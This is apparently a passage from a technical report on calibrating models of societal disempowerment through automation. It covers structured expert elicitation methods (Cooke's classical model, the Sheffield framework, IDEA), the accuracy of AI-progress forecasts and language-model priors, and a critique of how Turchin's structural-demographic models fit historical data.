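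In the revolt example, a Poisson model can easily match a total of 6, but with that total it would put all six revolts in a single decade only 3 times in 729 (0.4 per cent). The geometric model would do so 3 times in 28 (11 per cent). The data (0, 0, 6) are therefore a serious problem for the Poisson model, whatever the alternative is. Like history matching, such a check can reject every candidate model, but it doesn't give the probability of any of them.

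### The data needed for one more mechanism

Even exact Bayes factors may not distinguish two structures if the data are too coarse. To test this, Srikrishnan and Keller generated artificial data with their four-parameter flood-plain model, then compared that model with a three-parameter version in which nearby empty houses have no influence. They could calculate both likelihoods, so any failure to identify the right version came from the data and not from approximate Bayesian computation.

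When each house was recorded separately, 50 houses over 10 years were enough to give strong evidence that neighbours mattered. The yearly total of empty houses gave essentially no evidence either way, even for 100 houses over 50 years. A separate measure of predictive accuracy also failed to distinguish the versions of the model.

The small data sets also favoured the wrong version of the model. Records from 25 houses constrained the three-parameter version well but were too few for the four-parameter one, and the simpler version reproduced them better. More data showed that the simpler version had treated the effect of neighbours as an effect of floods, so it made households too sensitive to flooding and predicted too many empty houses in later years.

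Srikrishnan and Keller conclude that each additional parameter can considerably increase the data required, and advise starting with a simple model and adding mechanisms only when the evidence supports them. The exact numbers of houses and years should not be applied to other models, since they come from one artificial settlement and one random history. The contrast between individual records and totals is more general, and discouraging for historical work, where national totals are often all that survives. A feedback between groups may be real and important but have no distinguishable effect on such totals. Leaving it out for lack of evidence in the data could then understate the uncertainty in a forecast.

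### When two structures both fit

The two elite-share rules from the start of this section are in this position. Each has two parameters and can match the two observations exactly, so any Bayes factor between them would reflect only how much prior probability each rule places near its best fit. A modeller can therefore claim only that either rule could have produced the record.

Rival structures may still agree on some forecasts. If the modeller keeps every parameter pair whose outputs fall within three standard deviations of both observations, the original rule forecasts a rise in the elite share of between 0.007 and 0.059 at a relative wage of 0.5, and the rival rule forecasts a rise of between 0.005 and 0.033. Both rules imply an increase, but whether it would exceed three percentage points depends largely on the rule, so the modeller should report the two ranges separately. Averaging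 them would require defensible probabilities for the rules. Agreement between two structures is also limited evidence if other plausible structures remain untested.

The modeller can also work out which new observation would best distinguish the rival structures. For a 20-year episode at a relative wage of 1.0, the best-fitting versions predict rises of 0.002 and 0.004, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of one observation. At a relative wage of 0.6, they predict 0.023 and 0.016, which are more than three standard deviations apart. Uncertainty about the parameters would make this difference less clear, but one episode of very low wages would still be more informative than several ordinary ones.

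## Eliciting priors from experts for parameters without data

No society has run for decades with most of its work automated, so a model of gradual disempowerment will have parameters that no historical record constrains. Calibration leaves the priors for those parameters almost unchanged, and a forecast can depend heavily on them. The usual source is expert judgement. (Experts can also supply the discrepancy variances for history matching.)

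A modeller who emails a few specialists to ask each for a number learns little about how uncertain they are or what they based the number on. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues) describes structured elicitation as a documented, repeatable procedure that asks questions with clear operational meanings, guards against known biases and lets people check the answers.

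Elicitation starts with training. In *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study, a facilitator took each expert through a hypothetical example before asking the actual questions. The questions should concern quantities that someone could in principle observe. For example, instead of asking a historian for the coupling strength m, which nobody has observed, a facilitator can ask how much the elite share would change over 20 years at a relative wage of 0.8. Experts give quantiles instead of a single figure, and do so privately before any discussion, so that nobody anchors on the most confident speaker. They also write down their reasons, so that a later reader can see whether five similar answers rest on separate evidence or on one well-known book.

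### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s. It gives more weight to experts who quantify their uncertainty well on questions that the analyst can check. The analyst has to:

1. write about ten seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not;
2. ask each expert for the 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles of every seed quantity and every target quantity;
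3. score each expert's seed answers for calibration and for information;
4. multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff;
5. average the experts' distributions for the target quantities, using these weights.

The three quantiles create four intervals, and the true values should fall in them with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. If a share s_k of the N true values falls in interval k, which has probability p_k, then

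T = 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. It is therefore a p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's stated probabilities are right. The table shows two invented experts who answered ten seed questions.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | T | Calibration score |
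|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Anna | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |

For Anna, the sum is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or 0.751, and multiplying by 20 gives 15.0. Six of the ten true values fell outside her 90 per cent ranges, compared with an expected one if her ranges were well calibrated.

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a uniform one over a range that covers every expert's answers. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, while quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23. Giving ranges a third as wide therefore raises the information score about fivefold. Ben's calibration score is almost 380 times Anna's, so calibration affects the weights far more than information does.

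The analyst usually picks the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions, and often only one or two experts then influence the result. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of nine participants had calibration scores above 0.05, and together they received 93 per cent of the weight. Both were surgical residents, so seniority would have been a poor basis for the weights.

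Step 5 averages the experts' probabilities, not their quantiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) illustrates the difference with two experts whose 90 per cent ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely.

### The Sheffield framework and IDEA

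The Sheffield framework, which Oakley and O'Hagan developed, uses discussion instead of weights to combine opinions. The facilitator has to:

1. circulate a summary of the evidence and run a practice question;
2. have each expert privately write down a plausible range, a median and quartiles;
3. fit a distribution to each expert's answers and show all the curves to the group;
4. ask the experts to explain their differences;
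5. ask the group to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion;
6. fit a curve to that judgement, tell the group what it implies, adjust it until they accept it, and record the reasons.

The imagined observer in step 5 lets experts agree on a group distribution without giving up their own opinions. Discussion can also correct misunderstandings, which is useful when a question contains a vague word like "elite". But Hanea and colleagues warn that groups seeking consensus are prone to overconfidence, polarisation and groupthink, and that their results are hard for others to reproduce.

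IDEA keeps the discussion but drops the consensus. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, describe its four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the problem and privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the range contains the truth.
2. Discuss: the experts see one another's answers and compare their reasons and their readings of the question.
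3. Estimate: each expert privately answers again.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second answers, usually with equal weights.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level. A simple way is to stretch each range in proportion. Suppose an expert expects the elite share to rise by 2 percentage points and is 60 per cent confident in a range of 0.5 to 5. Multiplying the distance from 2 to each end of the range by 90/60 gives a 90 per cent range of −0.25 to 6.5. The new range includes a fall, which the expert may consider impossible, so the analyst should show it to the expert before using it. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this question format produces less overconfidence than asking for fixed quantiles.

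### The dispute over performance weights

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. This support was weaker than it looked, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the results. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the advantage would persist on other questions and whether the scoring encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly.

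Cooke and colleagues answered the first point with cross-validation on 49 newer studies. They used about 80 per cent of each study's seeds to set the weights and the rest to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Performance weights were slightly worse calibrated on average (0.43 against 0.54) but gave considerably narrower distributions.

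Much of the benefit for point forecasts came from pooling the experts' full distributions instead of averaging their medians. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the medians, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they pooled the distributions with equal weights and took the median of the result. It was 1.65 times as large as when they pooled them using a version of performance weights that varied by question. These performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12 per cent compared with equal weights.

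In an earlier paper, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested whether differences in experts' performance are due to chance. For each study, they randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the panel's members, 1,000 times. If the differences were due to chance, the real panel's average calibration should exceed 95 per cent of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others on questions of the same kind.

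Critics reply that a handful of seed questions cannot measure these differences. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. That is a reason not to rank two fairly good experts on ten questions, but it is a weaker objection to discounting Anna, who missed six times out of ten. Bad scores are also common, as only 133 of the 516 experts in the 2019 analysis had calibration scores above 0.05.

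Calleo also points out that the score assumes seeds are independent, when they often share a cause. A global rise in terrorism, for example, could push the figures for eight regions above every expert's median. In three social-science panels, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depend on modelling choices. If Anna and Ben's ten seeds carried only as much information as five independent ones, their scores would be 0.06 and 0.86, and Ben's would be about 15 times Anna's instead of about 380 times.

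One of those panels, on political violence, is close to the subject of gradual disempowerment. All 15 experts scored below 0.001, yet the standard procedure gave one of them 98 per cent of the weight. In Calleo's simulations, such optimised weights did little or no better than equal weights on new questions, while weights without a cutoff reduced the error by 13 to 19 per cent. Correcting for dependence made the scores more meaningful but did not improve the forecasts. A modeller who has good seed questions should therefore probably use performance weights without a cutoff, and also run the simulator with equal weights to see whether the choice matters.

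### From answers to a prior

Suppose w₀ is 1.0 in the elite-share example and the modeller needs a prior for m. At a relative wage of 0.8, the simulator predicts a 20-year rise of 25m × 0.2, or 5m. An expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 0.2, 1 and 5 percentage points for this rise. Dividing by 5 gives quantiles for m of 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.01. These are evenly spaced on a log scale, so a lognormal distribution fits them exactly, with a median of 0.002 and a standard deviation for ln m of ln 5 / 1.645, or 0.98.

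The modeller then draws values of m from this prior and runs the simulator under other conditions. At a relative wage of 0.5 the rise is 20m, with quantiles of 0.8, 4 and 20 percentage points. The original answer therefore implies a 5 per cent chance that more than a fifth of the population joins the elite within 20 years, which the expert may well find absurd.

The expert may decide that the first range was too wide and change it to 0.4, 1 and 2.5 points, which lowers the top quantile at a wage of 0.5 from 20 points to 10. But if the expert stands by the original range at 0.8 and still rejects the result at 0.5, the rule is probably wrong. For example, the elite may stop growing when it runs out of offices to fill, in which case the modeller should add that limit instead of narrowing the prior.

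If w₀ is also unknown, the modeller needs a second question, such as the change at a relative wage of 1.25. Calling the two changes a and b,

m = (a/25 − b/16) / 0.45 and w₀ = 0.8 + a/(25m)

The answers are unlikely to be independent, so the facilitator should ask for b at several assumed values of a. Separate priors for m and w₀ would omit this dependence and could give high probability to combinations that no expert considers plausible.

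A historian who already knows how the elite share changed in the two episodes will use that knowledge when estimating a parameter. Calibrating the model to the same episodes then counts that evidence twice and makes the posterior too narrow. It is safer to ask experts only about parameters that the targets do not constrain.

### What AI forecasts reveal about experts

A panel can do well on seed questions about familiar conditions and still misjudge something new. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator based the seed questions on past changes in food prices. Those questions test how well experts know the market and how honestly they state their uncertainty. They cannot test how well experts anticipate a break with the past such as Brexit, and automation on the scale of gradual disempowerment would be a much larger break.

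*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts of AI progress with the outcomes, which gives some idea of how experts cope with rapid change.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
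| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | no (most forecasters) | none so far |

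Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Skill at forecasting geopolitics therefore did not carry over well to this question.

It would be a mistake to respond by giving company leaders most of the weight in a model of society. The large misses concern how fast AI improves, which is an input to such a model. The couplings describe how that progress affects wages, taxes and political influence, and most forecasters have been right so far about the economic effects. But "no large effect yet" is easy to forecast correctly while the effects are small, so this record hardly tests anyone's view of the couplings.

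The misses also mostly went in the same direction, and faster progress than expected lies behind several of them. They should count as a few surprises rather than many, for the reason Calleo gives. Experts who read the same papers and talk to the same people will share errors that averaging cannot remove. If the errors of K experts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

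K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.8.

Current panels can supply some of the inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's eighth wave repeated a question from summer 2025 for the first time, which shows how people revise their views as evidence arrives. Questions that have since resolved could also serve as seed questions.

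Eliciting a coupling strength requires a conditional question, such as how much welfare spending would change if labour's share of national income fell to 40 per cent. Most such questions never resolve because the condition does not occur, so it is hard to find out which experts, or which AI forecasters, answer them well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between teams of ten professionals and ten bots on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how far this skill extends to conditional ones as an open question.

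### Priors from language models

A language model can suggest a prior in seconds. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler and Hellton (2025) found that language models got the direction of effects right, which is usually the easy part for a coupling, but that their moderately informative priors were often too confident.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) measured the overconfidence in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* by asking eleven language models, since superseded, for estimates and 95 per cent intervals on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning gave no consistent benefit. The team then used 30 per cent of the questions to learn how much to widen the intervals, and coverage on the rest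 came close to 95 per cent in most cases. Like Cooke's seed questions, this correction depends on known answers to similar questions, which is a weakness when the target is unprecedented.

Asking language models many times does not help much either. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, had models from two companies suggest priors for regression coefficients. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, reworded prompts and companies. With a correlation of 0.95, the formula above makes 20 draws worth 1.05 independent ones, so an analyst who treated them as independent would report a standard deviation more than four times too small. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to a panel of language models and finds them most useful when some members are unreliable, but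 no weighting can remove an error that every member shares.

The priors did contain some knowledge. On New York housing data from after the models were trained, Zou and Liu found that a language-model prior cut prediction error by 5.8 per cent compared with the best conventional prior. The gains were marginal on two other data sets, and on a fourth the average error rose. Across 18 further problems, the priors helped with six and hurt with four. Using the data to choose the prior's width limited the damage from a bad suggestion, but this is impossible for a parameter without data. For these parameters, a language model is more useful for finding evidence and objections to put to the experts than as another member of the panel.

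### Asking only for bounds

When experts cannot defend a full distribution, the modeller can ask for just the lowest and highest plausible values, as in the first two questions of the IDEA protocol. History matching requires only this range for each parameter.

The modeller should still ask about observable quantities and then convert the answers to parameter values. If experts think the 20-year rise at a relative wage of 0.8 could be from 0 to 5 percentage points, and w₀ is 1.0, then m lies between 0 and 0.01 and the rise at a wage of 0.5 lies between 0 and 20 points. This range is wide, but using it doesn't require assuming how likely each value is, as a uniform prior between the same bounds would.

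Experts can also be overconfident and set bounds too narrowly, and history matching never searches outside them. The modeller should therefore use the widest range that any expert can justify, and ask each expert to describe how the true value could fall outside it. If the experts disagree about the sign of an effect, the range should include zero.

Bounds also help the modeller decide which parameters are worth eliciting more fully. The modeller can run the simulator across the parameters' ranges, varying them together in case they interact. If a parameter hardly changes the forecast or the decision anywhere in its range, bounds are enough, and the panel can spend its time on the parameters with larger effects.

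## Fitting structural-demographic models to historical data

The elite-share rule in the running example comes from structural-demographic theory, which researchers have applied to societies from ancient Rome to present-day Japan. The sociologist Jack Goldstone set out the theory in 1991 to explain revolutions and rebellions in the early modern world, and Turchin later turned much of it into differential equations. It divides a society into the general population, the elites and the state, and tracks the pressure towards revolt that builds up in each over decades. It is not meant to predict triggers, such as the fruit vendor's self-immolation in Tunisia that set off the Arab Spring. The theory matters for modelling gradual disempowerment because its equations link the price of labour to political order, and researchers have compared the results with actual events.

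### The political stress index

Goldstone combined the pressures in one index, and Turchin later changed some of the formulas. The index is a product:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) represents popular distress, elite mobilisation potential (EMP) represents competition among elites, and state fiscal distress (SFD) represents the weakness of the state. In Turchin's version,

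MMP = (1/w) × urban share of the population × share aged 20 to 29

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN)

SFD = (national debt / GDP) × share of the public that distrusts the government

Here w is the relative wage, ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head, E is the number of elites, N is the total population and s is the number of government employees per head, so E/(sN) is the number of elites per government post. The urban share and the share of people in their twenties appear because crowds form more easily in cities and young adults are the easiest to radicalise.

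Only relative changes in Ψ are meaningful. Because Ψ is a product, halving the relative wage raises it as much as doubling the debt ratio. Turchin assumes these equal weights and does not estimate them. The formula also gives zero stress for a state without debt, however poor and divided its people are.

### Elite numbers and elite income

Historical records rarely count elites, so Turchin calculates E and ε from wages. Elite numbers change through births and deaths and through social mobility:

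dE/dt = rE + μN

where r is the natural growth rate and μ the net rate at which commoners join the elite. He assumes that

μ = m(w₀/w − 1)

where m and w₀ are the coupling strength and wage threshold of the running example. (Turchin writes μ₀ for m.) For the elite share e = E/N, the quotient rule gives

de/dt = (dE/dt)/N − e × (dN/dt)/N

If the whole population also grows at the rate r, the right-hand side is re + μ − re = μ, which is the elite-share rule m(w₀ − w)/w.

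For elite income, Turchin assumes that elites share everything that workers do not receive. If G is GDP, W the wage and L the number of workers, this surplus is G − WL. Dividing it by E, and then by GDP per head, gives

ε = (1 − λw)/e

where λ = L/N is the employed share of the population, about one half.

Together these equations produce a delay. When wages fall, 1 − λw rises at once, so elites grow richer and compete less. But the elite share then grows each year until elites are so numerous that their average income falls again.

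Substituting ε into the formula for EMP gives e²/(s(1 − λw)), so doubling the elite share quadruples EMP. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, object that the formula counts elite numbers twice. Squaring e also magnifies any error in it.

The income formula allocates no income to the state. Turchin considers this reasonable for nineteenth-century America, where the government accounted for a few per cent of GDP. For the twentieth century, he says, the state and the private sector need separate accounts. Yet *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) gives the same formula for the present-day United States.

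### Values assigned for the United States before 1861

Turchin's model of the years before the Civil War covers Massachusetts, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey. Country people move to the cities as farmland fills up, at the rate r(R/K)^θ, where R is the rural population and K the number of people the land can support. The relative wage in the cities rises when demand for labour grows faster than the urban population, and falls when it grows more slowly. Turchin set nearly all the parameter values by hand.

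| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rural growth rate r | 2.5% a year | US population growth fell from 3% to 2% between 1780 and 1860 |
| Rural capacity K | 3.5 million | Level at which the rural population settled after 1850 |
| Migration exponent θ | 5 | Compromise between 1 and 10 |
| Urban growth without migration | 1.5% a year | More deaths and fewer births in cities |
| Growth in labour demand | 3% a year | Middle of a range argued partly from the observed fall in wages |
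| Response of wages to demand | 0.5 | Assigned |
| Coupling strength m | 0.002 a year | Assigned |
| Wage threshold w₀ | 1 | Assigned |

The simulated relative wage rises until about 1820 and then falls, as the real one did. Elites grow from 1 per cent of the urban population to 2 per cent by 1860. Turchin holds state fiscal distress constant because the federal government had no fiscal crisis. Ψ rises sharply in the 1850s.

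Turchin acknowledges that the match to the population figures is unsurprising, because he used those figures to set parameters. The date of the turning point in wages, which looks like better evidence, depends on θ. Solving his equations gives a peak in wages at about 1801 for θ = 3, about 1815 for θ = 5 and about 1826 for θ = 10. With θ = 1, the cities grow by 9 per cent in the first year, three times as fast as the demand for labour, so wages fall from the start. He has a good reason to reject θ = 1, since few people leave the land while it is plentiful, but he offers no independent evidence for choosing 5 over 3.

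The comparison with political violence relies on a single civil war. *A Dynamic Analysis of American Socio-Political History* (Richerson, 2017), a largely favourable review of Turchin's later book on the United States, notes that instability followed the index by about ten years. One war cannot show how much that lag varies. The simulated elite pressure also keeps rising after 1860, but Turchin discounts this because the war changed the society the model describes.

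### The wage regression for 1927–2012

For the twentieth century Turchin estimated the wage equation statistically. He assumed that

W(t + τ) = a × (GDP per head)^α × (labour demand / labour supply)^β × C^γ

where the right-hand side refers to year t, τ is a lag, and C stands for "culture", meaning the laws, norms and bargaining power that push wages above or below the market level. Taking logarithms turns this into a linear regression. He measured labour demand as GDP divided by output per hour, labour supply as the size of the labour force, and culture as the smoothed real minimum wage. He expected the minimum wage to have little direct effect on other wages, and used it as a sign of how politicians and employers regarded workers' pay.

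With GDP per head alone, the regression had an R² of 0.73 (the share of the variance in wages that it explains) and missed the stagnation that began in the late 1970s. Adding labour demand and supply raised R² to 0.93, and adding the minimum wage raised it to 0.98. The fitted curve now flattened, but several years too early, so Turchin set the lag at five years to match the turning point. A final version, which allows for errors that persist from year to year, gave these exponents:

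| Predictor | Exponent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Labour demand / supply | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| Real minimum wage | 0.45 | 0.08 |

A 1 per cent rise in labour demand relative to supply thus goes with a wage about 1.65 per cent higher five years later, if the other two predictors stay the same.

The regression is good evidence that growth in GDP alone does not explain American wages. The model with all three predictors also scored best on an information criterion. Turchin finds it more striking that the lagged curve follows the smaller ups and downs after 1980, which he had not used to choose the lag. But he fitted the exponents partly to those years, so they are not an independent test. Richerson warns that judging models by variance explained tends to favor those that fit the noise and predict new data poorly. Fitting the regression to the years before 1980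 and forecasting the rest would have been a much stronger test.

The record also contains only one large reversal, and many other variables reversed at about the same time. Union coverage rose from 7 or 8 per cent of workers in the early 1930s to over 25 per cent after the war, then fell to about 12 per cent. It might serve as a proxy for culture, as the minimum wage does, but the two proxies could imply different effects for a future policy. The regression also does not establish the direction of causation. Legislators may raise the minimum wage because other wages have risen, and GDP divided by output per hour is roughly the number of hours worked, which itself depends on wages.

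The regression tests only the wage equation. Turchin simulated elite numbers for the same period using assigned values, m = 0.1 and w₀ = 1. The shape of the elite curve follows from the wage data, and he says that m determines only the size of the swing. The simulated elite share roughly triples after 1980. He compares this with the share of households worth over $1 million in 1995 dollars, which rose from 2.9 to 6.3 per cent between 1983 and 2007, and the share worth over $5 million, which rose from 0.29 to 1.26 per cent. The tripling lies between these two increases, but a different m would have given a different multiple. General economic growth also pushes households past a fixed dollar threshold, even if the elite is no larger relative to everyone else.

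### The forecast of unrest around 2020

In 2010 Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Turchin and Korotayev checked this prediction against a protest archive that ran to 2018 and was built largely from newspaper reports. They counted riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people. In the United States both had been rare since the 1960s wave subsided, and after 2010 both increased about tenfold. Britain showed a similar rise, which a separate structural-demographic study had also forecast.

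This success deserves some weight because Turchin published the forecast in advance, and it went against the recent trend at a time when some prominent writers were describing a long decline in violence. But he predicted only that unrest would rise, not by how much. If a rise had a probability of 50 per cent under a rival view, the outcome favours Turchin's theory by a Bayes factor of at most 2. If the probability was 20 per cent, the factor is at most 5.

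Someone who rejected the structural-demographic model could have expected unrest to rise for other reasons. Turchin's work also describes a separate 50-year cycle of American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which on its own would put the next peak around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev left this cycle out of the model and say that it would only have strengthened the forecast. Since the cycle and the model both predict a rise, the outcome cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Unrest rose at nearly the same time in France, Italy and Spain, for which no one had a fully developed model. A common structural cause could explain this, but so could a shared shock or protests spreading from one country to another.

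There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with an independent database of American political violence and found similar broad trends, but the comparison stops in 2010, just before the jump. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots in the United States, whereas the theory's historical cases are mostly revolutions and civil wars. A tenfold rise in demonstrations is evidence of discontent, but only weak evidence that a state is close to breaking down.

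Orlandi and Turchin (2025) set up a longer test in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*. They calculate the index from the 1990s to the present, project it to 2050 under several policy scenarios, and plan to compare the projections with events after ten years. They will need to specify beforehand which observable policies correspond to which scenario, because otherwise one of the projections is likely to resemble whatever happens.

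### Poland and the 93 per cent elite

Stachowiak and Pasek applied Turchin's equations to Poland, which had not been used to develop them. For recent decades, they could count elites directly from labour surveys. They included managers, senior officials, doctors, lawyers, professors and financial experts, plus a tenth of several other professions, such as engineers and journalists. They compared this count with the elite share that the equation predicts from wages, using Turchin's twentieth-century values, m = 0.1 and w₀ = 1.

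The predicted and observed elite shares disagreed badly. If the predicted share is set to 10 per cent in 1990, it falls to 2 per cent by 2020. If it is set to 10 per cent in 2020 instead, it is 22 per cent in 1998. If it is set to match the observed share in 1998, it is negative by 2020. Neither version of the index indicates a coming revolt. The index fluctuates when calculated with observed elites and declines steadily with predicted elites.

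Stachowiak and Pasek next extended the index back to 1950. They had no usable elite counts for the communist period, so they relied on the equation. They averaged several conflicting reconstructions of GDP, pieced together national debt figures from different sources, and left out distrust because no reliable polls existed. The resulting index climbs steeply in the 1970s and 1980s and peaks as communism falls.

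This apparent success depends mostly on elite mobilisation potential (EMP), which rises almost 200-fold over the period, while debt rises tenfold and mass mobilisation potential hardly changes. EMP depends on the square of the elite share of the population, so a fourteenfold rise in that share accounts for nearly all of its increase. The equation implies that elites made up 93 per cent of the population by the 1990s. Stachowiak and Pasek point out that low pay could not have driven people into the elite like this, because workers in state-owned industry would have earned much the same elsewhere and could not start large private firms. The index also remains 600 times as high today as in 1950, which they regard as an artefact. The peak is therefore evidence that Poland had a debt crisis, but very little evidence of elite overproduction.

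The value of m is part of the problem. Stachowiak and Pasek criticise Turchin for using 0.002 in one case and 0.1 in the other with little explanation. One of their simulated elite shares grows by 3 per cent of its value between 1995 and 2020 when m is 0.002, but quadruples when m is 0.1.

Much of this gap probably comes from units. Turchin's nineteenth-century variable is a share of the population, but his twentieth-century graph scales elite numbers so that their average for 1927–40 equals 1. If elites were then 2 per cent of the population, a change of 0.1 on that scale is 0.2 percentage points, or 0.002 as a share, so the two values of m would be equivalent. On this reading, a Polish model with a baseline of 10 per cent should have used 0.01, and the elite share would have moved a tenth as much. The threshold has a similar problem, because a relative wage of 1 means the pre-war American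 average in Turchin's graph but a wage equal to GDP per head in the Polish study.

Even with the units converted, nothing in the equation would keep the elite share between 0 and 100 per cent, and the share can drift even when wages fluctuate around w₀. With w₀ = 1, the share rises by 0.25m a year at a relative wage of 0.8 but falls by only 0.20m a year at 1.25. If 20-year spells of each alternate and m is 0.1, the share gains 10 percentage points every 40 years, although the average wage is slightly above the threshold. The elite share is its starting value plus m times a running total of (w₀/w − 1), so errors accumulate steadily and do not grow exponentially. Stachowiak and Pasek therefore go too far in describing the model's sensitivity to its parameters as a hallmark of chaos.

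They propose a logistic repair:

de/dt = m × e(1 − e) × (w₀ − w)/w

The new factor shrinks towards zero as e approaches either limit. A period of low wages that raised the elite share from 10 to 93 per cent in the original equation would raise it from 10 to about 20 per cent in this one. At an elite share of 2 per cent, the factor is 0.0196, so m = 0.1 has about the same effect as m = 0.002 in the original equation. Stachowiak and Pasek add that the upper limit should be below 100 per cent, since a group containing 90 per cent of the population is not an elite. They did not refit the Polish index with the repaired equation.

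They prefer to reinterpret e as resentment over low pay that accumulates over the years. This would explain why e could grow under communism, but it would make the equation harder to test, because counts of elites would no longer be relevant and nobody has measured resentment since 1950.

Dividing by the relative wage w causes a further problem in a model of gradual disempowerment. If automation pushed w down to 0.05, the original equation with m = 0.002 and w₀ = 1 would add 3.8 percentage points to the elite share every year, and everyone would belong to the elite within 27 years. The logistic factor would keep the share from passing 100 per cent, but the model would still move people into the elite because their labour had lost its value.

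### Case selection and changing proxies

Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have examined in detail, including the English Civil War, the French Revolution and the fall of the Ming dynasty. They concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used some of the same data to build the theory. Later studies used new data, and Turchin and Korotayev defend such "retrodiction" as a normal method in geology and astrophysics, where experiments are also impossible.

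New data do not solve the selection problem, because nearly all the listed cases are crises. Such cases can show that stress was high before a breakdown, but not how often high stress leads to one. If high stress preceded all twenty crises and also sixty periods that ended without one, the chance of a crisis under high stress would be 25 per cent.

Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Crises Averted*, partly address this by studying four societies that avoided the worst outcomes: early Republican Rome, nineteenth-century England and Russia, and the United States in the Progressive Era. They also report a sample of 168 historical crises, each scored by how many of 15 damaging outcomes occurred, such as civil war or the fall of a dynasty. The scores vary widely. Hoyer and colleagues conclude that similar pressures can lead to very different outcomes, and say that the theory does not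 specify the form or severity of a crisis.

This is a useful correction, but it weakens the theory as a forecasting tool. A structural-demographic crisis is defined here as a period of high risk, whether or not violence follows, so a peaceful outcome cannot count against the theory. All 168 cases are still crises, so a fair test would also need a sample of periods chosen by researchers who knew neither the stress nor the outcome.

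Proxies also vary from case to case. Hoyer and colleagues note that wages are a good measure of hardship in the United States, while access to farmland works better where few people worked for wages. According to Richerson, Turchin's book uses the number of lawyers per head to measure competition among American elites, and polarisation in the House of Representatives to measure their fragmentation. Turchin also counts how many new counties were named after local rather than national figures. Richerson finds some of these proxies quite clever, and each is defensible. But a researcher with three plausible proxies for each of five components can build 243 versions of the index, and some will probably peak at the right time by luck.

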